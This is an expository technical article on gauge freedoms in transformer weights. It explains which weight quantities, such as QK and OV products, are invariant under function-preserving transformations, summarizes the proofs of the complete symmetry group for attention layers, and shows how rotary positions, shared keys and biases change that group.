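# Gauge freedoms in transformer weights and which weight quantities are invariant

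## What it means for two sets of weights to be the same network

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For any trained transformer, infinitely many other weight settings give the same output on every input. A change of weights that preserves the output in this way is called a gauge freedom, or parameter symmetry.

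The observation that different weights can compute the same function is older than transformers. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), traces one form of it to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. If two hidden neurons swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. This matters more now because people draw conclusions about networks from their weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network, study weight matrices directly, and engineers use weights and their gradients to decide which parts of a model to delete.

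### A network with two weights

The network f(x) = abx has one input, one output and two weights, a and b. It computes 6x when a = 2 and b = 3, when a = 6 and b = 1, and when a = 200 and b = 0.03. For any nonzero number c, the pair (ca, b/c) computes the same function as (a, b), because c cancels in the product.

Let θ be a complete setting of the weights and f(θ, x) the output on input x. A transformation T of the weights is function-preserving if f(T(θ), x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every x. One example is multiplying a by c and dividing b by c. These rescalings form a group because rescaling by c and then by d is the same as rescaling by cd, c = 1 changes nothing, 1/c undoes c, and composition of transformations is always associative.

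The orbit of a point is the set of points reached by applying every member of the group to it. The orbit of (2, 3) is the set of pairs with ab = 6, a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The product ab is invariant because it has the same value everywhere on the curve, but a alone is not, because it takes every nonzero value there. Which quantities are invariant depends on the group. If c can only be positive, the orbit is a single branch and the sign of a is also invariant. The sign is no longer invariant if the group includes c = −1, which reverses it.

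Although a is not invariant, it changes in a known way, from a to ca. Such a quantity is equivariant. Gradients behave similarly. Suppose a loss L, the number that training tries to make small, depends on the weights only through p = ab. Its derivative with respect to a is b·L′(p), so when a grows by a factor c this derivative shrinks by c, while the derivative with respect to b grows by c. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, builds a critique of gradient-based measurements on this fact. The product of a weight and its own derivative is safe from this rescaling, because the two factors cancel. (The word "equivariant" has a neighbouring use. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, apply it to cases where a change of the weights alters the network's output in a predictable way.)

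The quotient is the space obtained by collapsing each orbit to a single point. For abx, it is essentially a line, with one point for each value of ab. Gauge fixing instead keeps the original plane and picks one standard representative from each orbit. The rule "a = 1" turns (2, 3) into (1, 6), while the rule "a and b have equal size, and a is positive" turns it into (√6, √6), roughly (2.45, 2.45). Neither rule is more correct, though one may be more convenient for a given calculation.

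The exception covered by "essentially" is the zero function, which has three orbits: the origin, the pairs (a, 0) with a nonzero, and the pairs (0, b) with b nonzero. No rescaling carries (5, 0) to (0, 5), yet both compute 0. So although all settings on one orbit compute the same function, settings on other orbits may compute it too. Zhao and colleagues call the set of all weight settings that compute one function a fiber, and they call a symmetry group complete when every fiber is a single orbit. For feedforward networks with the tanh activation, mathematicians have proved, under certain conditions, that any two settings with the same function are related by neuron swaps and sign flips. Swaps and rescalings are not always enough for networks with the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The single neuron ReLU(wx + v) computes the zero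 function at w = 0, v = 0 and also at w = 0, v = −1, and no rescaling or swap connects the two.

The same holds when matrices replace a and b. The two-layer linear network f(x) = W_2 W_1 x, with h hidden units, computes the same function after W_1 becomes g W_1 and W_2 becomes W_2 g^(-1), for any invertible h by h matrix g. These matrices form the group GL(h), which includes the rescalings of single coordinates as well as O(h), the rotations and reflections. A transformer has several places where it multiplies two weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, and each is a version of abx.

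### Why "gauge", and how far the comparison goes

The word "gauge" comes from physics. In 1918 Hermann Weyl, trying to bring electromagnetism into general relativity, proposed that the laws of nature might stay the same under a change of scale. He took the term from standard measures, as in railway gauge. Physicists later replaced his scale factor with a phase but kept the word. The abx example happens to be a gauge transformation in Weyl's original sense of a change of scale.

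The modern sense is broader. Gomes (2022), in *Why gauge?*, summarizes it as the idea that a "descriptively redundant language" describes nature best. The standard example is the electric potential. In a passage from Maxwell quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025), charging and discharging the outside of a closed metal vessel raises and lowers the potential of every object inside, with no effect on the objects. Many potentials correspond to the same field strength, and the force on a charge depends on the field strength. The potential corresponds to the weight a, and the field strength to the product ab. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, applies this idea to attention, remarking that physical "theories often have fewer observables than parameters".

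Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, applied the term to whole transformers. He defines a gauge transformation as an invertible rule for changing the weights that can be stated without knowing their values and that leaves the predicted next-token distribution identical for all inputs. The intermediate states typically do change. He also interprets the layers of a transformer as time steps of a discretized gauge field. This is the weaker part of the paper, because he has to add new rotation matrices to the architecture to get an independent rotation at each layer. He notes that the number of redundant directions stays the same, since each added matrix brings as much new freedom as it brings parameters.

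In physics, a gauge transformation can differ from one point of spacetime to the next, and the gauge field that makes this possible has its own dynamics. An ordinary transformer has no such field, but it shares the redundancy, in that different weights can produce the same output. Ferko, Frank and colleagues (2026) made this shared redundancy precise in *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory*, where they treat the output of a network with randomly drawn weights as a physical field. Rotating the inputs of a simple feedforward network, with a matching rotation of its first-layer weights, is a physical symmetry if the rotation leaves the weight distribution unchanged, and it constrains how outputs at different inputs correlate. Rotating the internal coordinates of an attention head leaves the output fixed for every setting of the weights, and the equation that would normally supply a constraint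 reduces to 0 = 0. They class this freedom as a redundancy of the parameters, like a gauge symmetry.

Physicists and philosophers also argue over whether gauge redundancy is superfluous. Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2018), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, hold that any theory representing a rich collection of local fields needs it. Their argument depends on locality in physics and does not transfer to a file of weights. Anyone can read the entries in such a file, but it is unclear what an entry tells us about the function the network computes.

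*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that in geometric deep learning, "gauge" often means the choice of local axes on a curved space where the data lie. That is a freedom in describing data and has no direct bearing on weights.

### Every input, or only some

A gauge freedom preserves the output on every input. Several looser kinds of symmetry preserve less, and Zhao and colleagues give them separate definitions.

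A loss symmetry is a change to the weights that preserves the loss but may change the network's output. For example, if a network computes abx and the loss depends only on the square of that output, replacing a with −a flips the sign of every output without changing the loss. Another example is a linear network Wx in self-supervised learning, where the loss depends only on inner products between pairs of outputs. Rotating W changes the outputs but not the loss.

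A data-dependent symmetry preserves the output on a particular batch. In f(x) = a x_1 + b x_2, if x_2 is zero throughout a dataset, changing b has no effect on that dataset, but it does change the output on any input where x_2 is nonzero. In a two-layer network whose hidden activations are never all zero at once, one can multiply the first layer by any invertible matrix and adjust the second layer to compensate, but the adjustment depends on the input, so the output is guaranteed to be preserved only on that input. Distribution symmetries preserve only an average over the data, so individual outputs may change as long as the changes cancel. Every exact symmetry is also a symmetry in both of these looser senses, but the reverse is not true.

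A symmetry can also be restricted to particular parameter values. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls such symmetries "accidental". For example, a ReLU unit that never fires on any allowed input contributes nothing, so its outgoing weights can take any values. In abx, b can likewise take any value when a = 0. Van Nierop's requirement that the rule not refer to the weights excludes these cases.

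From here on, "gauge freedom" means the exact kind, which holds for every input and every setting of the weights. The function cannot determine the value of a quantity that varies along an exact gauge freedom, but a quantity that varies along a direction that is flat only on the available data may reflect a real difference that the data do not reveal.

"Exact" refers to real-number arithmetic. Computers round, so two equivalent copies of a model agree only up to rounding error. Kim therefore begins each comparison by measuring the largest difference between the two copies' logits, the raw scores a network produces before converting them into probabilities.

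### The parts of a transformer

The description below is for a GPT-style language model and takes its framing from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The embedding matrix W_E maps each token to a column vector x of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each later layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers alternate between attention, which moves information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

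An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V have size d_h by d, where the head's internal width d_h is often 64 or 128, and W_O has size d by d_h. At position i the head does the following:

1. It forms a query q_i = W_Q x_i, and for each position j up to i a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j.
2. It scores each pair by q_i^T k_j, usually divided by the square root of d_h.
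3. A softmax turns the scores for position i into positive numbers A_ij that sum to one.
4. The head adds W_O times the sum of A_ij v_j over all j to the stream at position i.

If we substitute step 1 into the later steps, the abx pattern appears twice. Without rotary positions (which rotate queries and keys according to token position), W_Q and W_K affect the output only through the QK matrix W_Q^T W_K, and W_V and W_O only through the OV matrix W_O W_V.

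The MLP computes W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is a nonlinear activation function applied to each coordinate. The MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use a gated version with a third matrix: W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

Most current models apply a normalization step before each read from the stream. RMSNorm divides x by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first and usually adds a learned shift at the end. After the last layer and one more normalization, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into one logit per token in the vocabulary.

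W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in, W_gate, W_up and W_U are read matrices, which take their input from the stream, and W_E, W_O, W_out and W_down are write matrices, which add their output to it. Elhage and colleagues remark that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. They leave out normalization here, as well as biases, the constant vectors that some models add after a matrix multiplication.

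### Rows and columns

This section treats vectors as columns, with matrices acting from the left. Elhage et al., Bento et al. and Ferko et al. follow the same convention, as does *CrossGMN* (2026), which stores tokens as columns of a matrix. Many other papers store tokens as rows and multiply from the right, including Kim and *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026). Zhao et al. use columns for feedforward networks and rows for attention.

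| | Vectors as columns | Vectors as rows |
|---|---|---|
| Query | W_Q x | x W_Q |
| Size of W_Q | d_h by d | d by d_h |
| QK matrix | W_Q^T W_K | W_Q W_K^T |
| OV matrix | W_O W_V | W_V W_O |
| Rotating the stream | x becomes R x | x becomes x R |

Transposing every matrix converts between row and column notation and reverses the order of each product. Copying a formula from one notation to the other without transposing can give a wrong answer that looks reasonable. In row notation, W_Q W_K^T is the QK matrix, which stays the same under any change of the head's internal coordinates. In column notation, the same expression is a d_h by d_h matrix, and rotating those coordinates generally changes it.

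### The same claim, true of one file and false of another

Suppose someone finds that the entry in row 3, column 17 of a head's W_V is unusually large. Dividing row 3 of W_V by 1,000 and multiplying column 3 of W_O by 1,000 makes that entry 1,000 times smaller without changing the model's output on any input. The observation is true of the original weight file and false of the new one, so it is not a fact about the function that both files compute.

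Pruning decisions can depend on which of two equivalent sets of weights is used. Kim took a version of ELECTRA, a text model, trained for the two-way sentiment task SST-2, and rescaled the query and key weights of its heads by reciprocal factors. The rescaled copy made the same predictions as the original. Kim then ranked the heads in each copy by raw gradient size and deleted 22 of them. Four of the 22 differed between the copies. One pruned model scored 94.84% on the validation set and the other 50.92%, which is about chance.

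Kim applied that rescaling deliberately, and the gap was the largest in 14 such pruning tests, so it doesn't estimate the usual damage. Milder changes of this kind also occur unintentionally. Kim found that paired query and key matrices in eight public models already had unequal norms, and balancing them required corrections between 0.837 and 1.077. Some compression tools also equalize weight ranges across adjacent layers, or rotate a model's internal coordinates before deleting rows and columns. Gradients measured after such a step are in whatever coordinates the tool produced.

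## Attention heads: the freedom in query-key and value-output matrices

The two ELECTRA copies in Kim's pruning test differed by a reciprocal rescaling of each head's query and key weights. This rescaling is a special case of a larger freedom. As in the two-layer linear network, one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse inside the QK product, and another such pair inside the OV product, without changing the head's output.

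### Changing coordinates inside one head

Take a head without rotary positions and any invertible d_h by d_h matrix M. Replace W_Q by M W_Q and W_K by M^(-T) W_K, where M^(-T) is the inverse of the transpose of M. The query at position i becomes M q_i, the key at position j becomes M^(-T) k_j, and their score is

(M q_i)^T (M^(-T) k_j) = q_i^T M^T M^(-T) k_j = q_i^T k_j.

No score changes, so the softmax produces the same attention weights as before.

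Replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N^(-1), for any invertible matrix N, leaves the head's output unchanged. Each value becomes N v_j. Because the attention weights A_ij are scalars, the weighted sum of the values is also multiplied by N on the left, and the N^(-1) in the new output matrix cancels it before the head writes to the residual stream.

The transpose appears only in the query-key case because a score is an inner product of two vectors that both change. Applying the same M to queries and keys preserves the scores only when M^T M is the identity, which makes M a rotation or reflection. M and N can be chosen independently of each other and separately for each head. If keys and values have different widths, as some papers allow, M and N have different sizes.

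Because queries, keys and values are intermediate results, Elhage and colleagues analyzed the QK and OV matrices instead. The QK matrix turns a pair of residual stream vectors into an attention score, and the OV matrix turns a vector read at one position into a vector written at another. Both matrices are d by d, and the head's internal width d_h limits only their rank.

This also simplifies comparing heads from different models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) matches the heads of two separately trained models. It measures the mismatch between two heads as the squared difference between their QK matrices plus the squared difference between their OV matrices. M and N cancel in the QK and OV matrices, so the method doesn't have to search for them.

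### A head of width two

Let d = 3 and d_h = 2, and let M have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Its inverse transpose has rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1). The table lists each matrix by its rows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 5), (0, 1, 1) |
| W_K | (2, 0, 4), (1, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 2), (0, 3, −2) |
| QK matrix W_Q^T W_K | (2, 0, 4), (1, 3, 0), (5, 3, 8) | (2, 0, 4), (1, 3, 0), (5, 3, 8) |

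For the stream vectors x_i = (1, 1, 0) and x_j = (0, 1, 1), the original head has query (1, 1) and key (4, 3), which gives a score of 7. The new head has query (3, 1) and key (2, 1), and the score is again 7. If we had multiplied both matrices by M, the key would have been (11, 3) and the score 36.

The zeros have also moved. W_Q now has a 1 instead of a 0 in row 1, column 2, and W_K has gained a zero in row 2, column 1. Each matrix's sparse structure therefore differs between the two files, but the QK matrix has its two zeros in the same places in both.

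### Biases, and what the softmax ignores

In models with biases, such as GPT-2, q = W_Q x + b_Q, k = W_K x + b_K and v = W_V x + b_V, and a bias b_O is added to the layer's output. The query, key and value biases must transform with their matrices, so b_Q becomes M b_Q, b_K becomes M^(-T) b_K, and b_V becomes N b_V. The output bias b_O does not change, because it is added after W_O.

Biases also bring freedoms of their own. A softmax ignores any constant added to all its inputs, because the constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Write out the score with biases:

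q_i^T k_j = q_i^T W_K x_j + q_i^T b_K.

The last term does not depend on j, so at each position i it adds the same constant to every score, which does not change the softmax output. In a head without rotary positions, the key bias can therefore take any value without affecting the head's output.

The value bias is redundant with the output bias. The attention weights at each position sum to one, so b_V contributes W_O b_V to the output for every input. Adding a vector c to b_V and subtracting W_O c from b_O therefore leaves the output unchanged.

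Adding the same constant to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax unchanged, but without biases this gives the QK matrix no extra freedom. Adding a matrix D to the QK matrix preserves the attention weights only if, for each x, x^T D y has the same value for every y. That value is zero at y = 0, so it is zero for every y, and D must be zero. In a table of scores with one row per query token and one column per key token, only differences within a row affect attention, so a large score doesn't indicate strong attention if the rest of the row is equally large.

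### Reordering the heads

An attention layer sums its heads' outputs, so swapping two heads does not change the layer's output as long as each head's W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O move together. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes this as a permutation of whole blocks, since weight files usually store all the heads of a layer side by side in one large matrix.

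Moving single coordinates from one head to another generally changes the function, because each head applies its own softmax to its own scores. *Interfaces and Modules* counts the cases for two heads of width four, whose eight internal coordinates have 40,320 permutations. If each permutation acts on queries, keys and values alike, 1,152 of them keep each head's coordinates together and preserve the function. The other 39,168 mix coordinates from different heads and generally do not preserve it.

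*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares attention heads to MLP neurons, which can also be swapped with each other or rescaled. But a head's output inside the layer is a vector, so any invertible matrix can take the place of the neuron's single scale factor.

The gauge freedom of a layer with H heads consists of one M and one N per head, plus a reordering of the heads. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes this as a wreath product, a group in which permutations shuffle several copies of another group. Some papers write an ordinary product sign instead. That notation is loose because transforming head 1 and then swapping heads 1 and 2 gives different weights from swapping them first and then transforming head 1.

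### Why there are no others

These changes preserve the function, but other changes, perhaps ones that alter several heads at once, might do so too. In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) settled whether any do for a single attention layer without biases. They were building networks that take another network's weights as input, for example to predict its accuracy, and wanted them to respect exactly the right symmetries.

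Let A_h be the QK matrix of head h, with the usual division by √d_h absorbed, and let B_h be its OV matrix. Their first theorem states that if the QK matrices all differ and the heads' outputs sum to zero for every input sequence of every length, then every B_h is zero. So no combination of heads can reproduce a head whose QK matrix differs from all of theirs. The proof in column notation is as follows.

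1. Feed the layer a sequence made of one vector x and n copies of another vector y. Look at a single coordinate of the output at x's position, and let β_h be the row of B_h that produces it. Head h places a total weight of n / (n + exp(s_h)) on the copies of y, where s_h = x^T A_h (x − y), and the remaining weight on x.
2. Set y = x. Every head now returns a plain average of identical vectors, which is x, so the sum of β_h x over all heads is zero. This holds for every x, so the rows β_h add up to zero.
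3. Use this to cancel the part of the output proportional to x. With z = x − y, what remains is that the sum over h of β_h z / (n + exp(s_h)) equals zero.
4. The QK matrices all differ, so one can choose x and z to make the numbers s_h = x^T A_h z all different. They stay different for every z in some small region.
5. Replace z by tz and vary t. Each s_h becomes t s_h, and for a suitable n the functions 1 / (n + exp(t s_h)) are linearly independent. The sum can vanish only if β_h z = 0 for each head separately. Since this holds for a whole region of z, β_h is zero. The same argument works for every other output coordinate.

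The linear independence in step 5 takes the most work. Tran and colleagues prove it by induction on the number of heads, treating n as a continuous variable. They let n approach a negative value at which one entry of a determinant grows without bound while the others stay bounded, which shows that the determinant is not zero for every n. Because the determinant is a ratio of polynomials in n, it can be zero at only finitely many values, so it is nonzero for some positive whole number n.

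The argument needs sequences of more than two tokens. Suppose two heads have the same OV matrix B and opposite QK matrices, A and −A. On a two-token sequence (x, y), the weight one head puts on y equals the weight the other puts on x. Together they output B(x + y) for any A, so A cannot be recovered from two-token inputs. A third token breaks this cancellation. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves independence with three-token inputs, observing only a single number computed at the last position. The result carries over to GPT-style models, where only the last position attends to the whole sequence.

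Tran and colleagues' second theorem turns independence into a complete list of symmetries. It compares two settings of a layer's weights under four conditions:

- (a) The head widths do not exceed the stream width d.
- (b) Every QK matrix and every OV matrix has full rank. Together with (a), this means rank equal to the head width, the most a head can reach.
- (c) The QK matrices in the first setting all differ from one another.
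- (d) The same is true of the second setting.

Under these conditions, the two settings compute the same function if and only if we can turn one into the other by transforming each head with its own M and N and then reordering the heads.

The calculation at the start of this section proves one direction. For the other, we subtract the two functions, which gives zero, and group the heads of both layers by QK matrix. Independence then implies that for every matrix A, the OV matrices of the heads with QK matrix A have the same sum in both layers. By (c) and (d), each sum contains at most one head, and by (b) that head's OV matrix is nonzero. Each head in the first layer therefore has exactly one partner in the second with the same QK and OV matrices, and this pairing gives the reordering.

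We can recover M from W_Q^T W_K = W_Q'^T W_K', where the primes mark the second setting. Since the product has rank d_h, the rows of W_Q and the rows of W_Q' both form bases of the same space, so a unique invertible M satisfies W_Q' = M W_Q. Substituting gives W_Q^T (M^T W_K' − W_K) = 0. The columns of W_Q^T are linearly independent, so M^T W_K' = W_K, and therefore W_K' = M^(-T) W_K. The same reasoning applied to W_O W_V gives N.

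Tran and colleagues point out that randomly initialized weights practically always satisfy these conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee that the conditions still hold after training. The theorem also covers only an isolated attention layer whose inputs can be any real vectors. Tran and colleagues leave the full symmetry group of a transformer block for future work.

### A second proof, and tests on GPT-2

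Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, find the same group for standard attention, made up of one GL(d_k) and one GL(d_v) per head and the permutations of the heads. They also cover rotary position embeddings, which make the query-key part of the group much smaller.

Their conditions largely overlap with Tran and colleagues', though they look different. They require each projection matrix to have full column rank, which in row notation means that no internal coordinate of a head is a combination of the others. When d_h is at most d, this is equivalent to condition (b), because the product W_Q^T W_K has rank d_h exactly when both matrices have full rank. Instead of requiring distinct QK matrices, they assume "head-wise attention controllability". Judging by the name, this means that inputs must be able to change one head's attention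 pattern independently of the others, which is impossible for two heads with the same QK matrix.

The proof begins with infinitesimal symmetries, the directions in which the weights can move without changing the output to first order. Set M = I + εX for a small number ε and any matrix X. Then M^(-T) is approximately I − εX^T, and the first-order change in the QK matrix is W_Q^T X^T W_K − W_Q^T X^T W_K = 0. Every X therefore gives such a direction, and the same holds for N. These directions form the group's Lie algebra, and Wang and Wang prove that it consists of exactly one full set of d_k by d_k matrices and one full set of d_v by d_v matrices per head.

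A Lie algebra describes only continuous motion from the identity, so it does not capture discrete changes such as swapping two heads. Wang and Wang therefore also show that any two equivalent settings must have the same attention weights up to a reordering of the heads, and that the query-key transformation must be independent of the value-output one.

They also tested GPT-2 models from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations in the group preserved the outputs "to machine precision", which is roughly one part in ten million for 32-bit numbers, and transformations outside it produced "large errors". The first result is good evidence that the formulas are right and correctly implemented. The second rules out only the transformations they tried, so the claim that the group contains every valid transformation depends on the proofs.

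The word "complete" also needs a qualification for GPT-2. The group Wang and Wang name consists of invertible matrices and permutations, so it does not include two freedoms that GPT-2 has, the free key bias and the exchange between value and output biases.

### When two heads share a QK matrix

Conditions (c) and (d) exclude heads with equal QK matrices. Two such heads have identical attention patterns on every input, so they affect the output only through the sum of their OV matrices. Changing those matrices from 3B and 4B to 100B and −93B, for example, leaves the layer's output unchanged. No choice of M and N or reordering of the heads turns one set of weights into the other.

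Deleting a head and recording how much the output changes, a common way to measure the head's importance, gives misleading results here. The two intact layers compute the same function, but deleting the first head leaves 4B in one version and −93B in the other.

When two heads share a QK matrix, the freedom is larger than trading multiples of B. The sum of their OV matrices, W_O1 W_V1 + W_O2 W_V2, equals the product of two larger matrices, one with W_O1 and W_O2 side by side and one with W_V1 stacked on W_V2. The two heads therefore act as a single head whose values are twice as wide, and any invertible 2d_h by 2d_h matrix can be inserted with its inverse between the two factors without changing the output. This mixes value coordinates between the heads, which would generally change the output if their attention patterns differed.

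Theus and colleagues use the same fact to split heads. A head with OV matrix B computes the same thing as two heads that share its QK matrix and have OV matrices αB and (1 − α)B, for any real number α. Splitting requires a free slot, either in a larger model or at a head whose OV matrix is zero. That head's QK matrix doesn't affect the output, so one can change it to match that of a working head, then gradually shift OV weight across without changing the output.

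To align independently trained models, including models of different widths, Theus and colleagues let each head of one model spread over several slots of the other. A head's shares must add up to one, and no slot may receive more than one head. They combined this with reorderings of MLP neurons and rotations of the residual stream, and found straight paths with little or no extra loss between separately trained GPT-2 models and between separately trained vision transformers.

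Training can produce heads that share a QK matrix, at least when an extra loss term encourages symmetry. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention*, trained one attention layer with 32 heads to take three numbers a, b and c and output b + c, c + a and a + b modulo 15. Adding the same number to all three inputs shifts every answer by twice that number, and the extra loss term encouraged the layer to respect this symmetry. Of the 32 heads, 26 settled into 15 groups, with the heads in each group sharing a QK matrix: one group of three, nine pairs and five single heads. Projected onto a suitable plane, the 15 QK matrices formed a regular 15-sided polygon.

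The OV matrices of the individual heads formed no such polygon, but their sums within each group did, so an analyst who plotted one head at a time would have missed the pattern. The setting is artificial, though. Without the extra loss term, the layer learned the task but did not become symmetric, and the run modulo 15 scored 100% on its training data and 0% on the test data. The experiment shows that gradient descent can produce shared QK matrices, but not how often language models have them.

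Ông and Bökman also give a general result that needs no condition on the heads. They group the heads by QK matrix and add up the OV matrices in each group. Groups with a zero total, which they call dead, contribute nothing. For sequences of at least three tokens, the layer's function determines exactly the list of QK matrices with their nonzero totals.

### When a product loses rank

Condition (b) fails if a QK or OV matrix has rank below d_h. Suppose d_h = 2 and the second row of W_Q is zero. The second coordinate of every query is then zero, so the second row of W_K can take any value without affecting the scores. Varying M produces only some of these values. If M leaves W_Q unchanged, the new second row of W_K must be a linear combination of the two old rows, so choosing a row outside their span puts the weights on a different orbit. This is the matrix version of abx at a = 0, where b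 becomes free.

Trained weights seldom produce an exact zero, but they can come close, and then directions that should affect the function have very little effect on it. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) shows how this compounds over several single-head attention layers without a causal mask. For softmax and similar functions, it proves that the input-output function generically determines each layer's effective scores and one combined value map.

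Exceptions arise when an early layer collapses. If its QK matrix is zero, every position outputs the same average. Without a residual connection, the next layer then receives identical vectors at every position, so its attention weights make no difference and its QK matrix does not affect the output. Konda classifies such cases and also measures how sensitivity falls near them. When the query and key weights of all layers shrink together in proportion to a small number ε, the sensitivity of the output to those weights scales as ε in the first layer, ε^5 in the second and ε^17 in the third. At ε = 0.1, the third-layer effect is of order 10^(-17), smaller than the relative rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. The weights in that layer are identifiable in theory, but no ordinary computation of the output could recover them.

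Identifying a network is easier with access to its intermediate states. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) identifies generic stacks of multi-head attention layers from a fixed set of test inputs, the same for every network, if the layers' hidden outputs are available as well as the final output.

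## How rotary positions, shared keys and query-key normalization shrink the freedom

M can be chosen freely in every head only if the head compares queries and keys by a plain inner product. Many recent language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, first rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. Some also share one set of keys and values among several heads, or rescale every query and key to a standard length. All three changes restrict M, and sharing keys and values also restricts N.

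### The score with rotary positions

A rotary position embedding (RoPE) groups the d_k coordinates of a head's queries and keys into d_k/2 planes. At position t, it rotates plane j by the angle tθ_j, where the frequencies θ_j are constants of the architecture, usually θ_j = 10000^(−2(j−1)/d_k). With d_k = 64, the fastest plane turns by one radian per token, and the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens to make a full turn.

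Let R(t) be the block-diagonal matrix with these 2 by 2 rotations on its diagonal. A query at position s and a key at position t then have the score

(R(s) q)^T (R(t) k) = q^T R(t − s) k,

because undoing a rotation by s and then rotating by t amounts to rotating by t − s. The score depends on position only through the offset D = t − s. In a GPT-style model D is zero or negative.

With rotary positions, a general M can change the attention scores, as the width-two head from the previous section shows. That head had q = (1, 1) and k = (4, 3), and M had rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Suppose the two coordinates form one rotary plane, and consider an offset at which it has turned by 90 degrees, so that R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The rotated key is (−3, 4) and the score is 1. After the change of coordinates, the query is (3, 1), the key is (2, 1), the rotated key is (−1, 2), and the score is −1.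 At offset zero, both versions still score 7. The scores differ at the 90-degree offset because M^T R M^(-T) has rows (1, −2) and (1, −1), so it is not equal to R.

Rotary positions also remove the freedom in the key bias b_K. The bias now adds the term q^T R(t − s) b_K to the attention score. This term varies with the key's position, so the softmax no longer cancels it.

### Which changes of coordinates survive

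Suppose W_Q and W_K have full rank, so that queries and keys can be any vectors. Replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with M' W_K leaves the scores unchanged exactly when M^T R(D) M' = R(D) for every offset D.

The quickest route sets D = 0, which gives M' = M^(-T), as before. This proves slightly less than it seems to, because offset zero occurs only when a token attends to itself. The query and key then come from the same stream vector x, and x^T A x depends only on the symmetric part of A. Two nonzero offsets avoid the problem:

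1. Write R for R(1), so that R(2) = R². Offset 1 gives M' = R^(-1) M^(-T) R.
2. Put this into the equation for offset 2. It becomes M^T R M^(-T) R = R², so M^T R M^(-T) = R.
3. M^T therefore commutes with R. Taking transposes, M commutes with R^(-1) and so with R and all its powers, and step 1 reduces to M' = M^(-T).

The commutant of the rotations is the set of matrices M that commute with every R(D). We can find it by dividing M into 2 by 2 blocks, where block (p, q) maps plane q to plane p. Any 2 by 2 block is a sum X + Y, where X = aI + bJ, J is the quarter turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and Y is a multiple of a reflection. X commutes with rotations, while moving a rotation past Y reverses its direction. So if M commutes with every R(D), then X = 0 unless θ_p = θ_q, and Y = 0 unless θ_p = −θ_q, up to full turns. The usual frequencies are all different and lie between 0 and 1, so every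 off-diagonal block is zero and each diagonal block has the form aI + bJ.

Such a block rotates its plane and stretches it evenly, which is the same as multiplying a complex number by a + bi. It is invertible unless a and b are both zero. M therefore corresponds to d_k/2 nonzero complex numbers, and the allowed choices of M form the group (C*)^(d_k/2), where C* stands for the nonzero complex numbers. The group's dimension is d_k, down from d_k squared. In the example, the allowed matrix M = 2I + J turns the query into (1, 3) and the key into (1, 2), and the scores remain 7 at offset zero and 1 at 90 degrees.

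*Power law graph attention* (2026) points out that this commutant calculation is classical linear algebra. The commutant contains the multiples of the identity for any rotary frequencies, so the reciprocal rescaling that Kim applied to ELECTRA also preserves the output of a rotary model. RoPE doesn't act on values, so the value-output freedom is unchanged. For d_k = d_v = 64, a head's total freedom drops from 8,192 dimensions to 4,160, nearly all of it on the value-output side.

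The size of the group depends on which planes share a frequency. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that if m planes share a frequency, M can mix them by any invertible m by m complex matrix. Coordinates that are not rotated can be mixed by any invertible real matrix. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) includes models that rotate only half of each head's coordinates. In such a head with d_k = 64, the 32 fixed coordinates would allow any matrix in GL(32), and the whole group would have 1,056 dimensions.

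Rotary planes with nearly equal frequencies can be mixed approximately freely, though this is not a gauge freedom. With d_k = 64, the two slowest planes turn by about 8 and 10 degrees over 1,000 tokens, so mixing them changes the attention scores only a little on short texts.

Other ways of encoding position do not restrict M. Sinusoidal positions, for example, are vectors added to the input before attention. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, observe that this only shifts the inputs and leaves the symmetry unchanged. Adding a number to each score based on the distance between tokens also leaves M unrestricted, because q^T k does not change. Wang and Wang group "relative encodings" with RoPE, but the restriction comes from the rotations.

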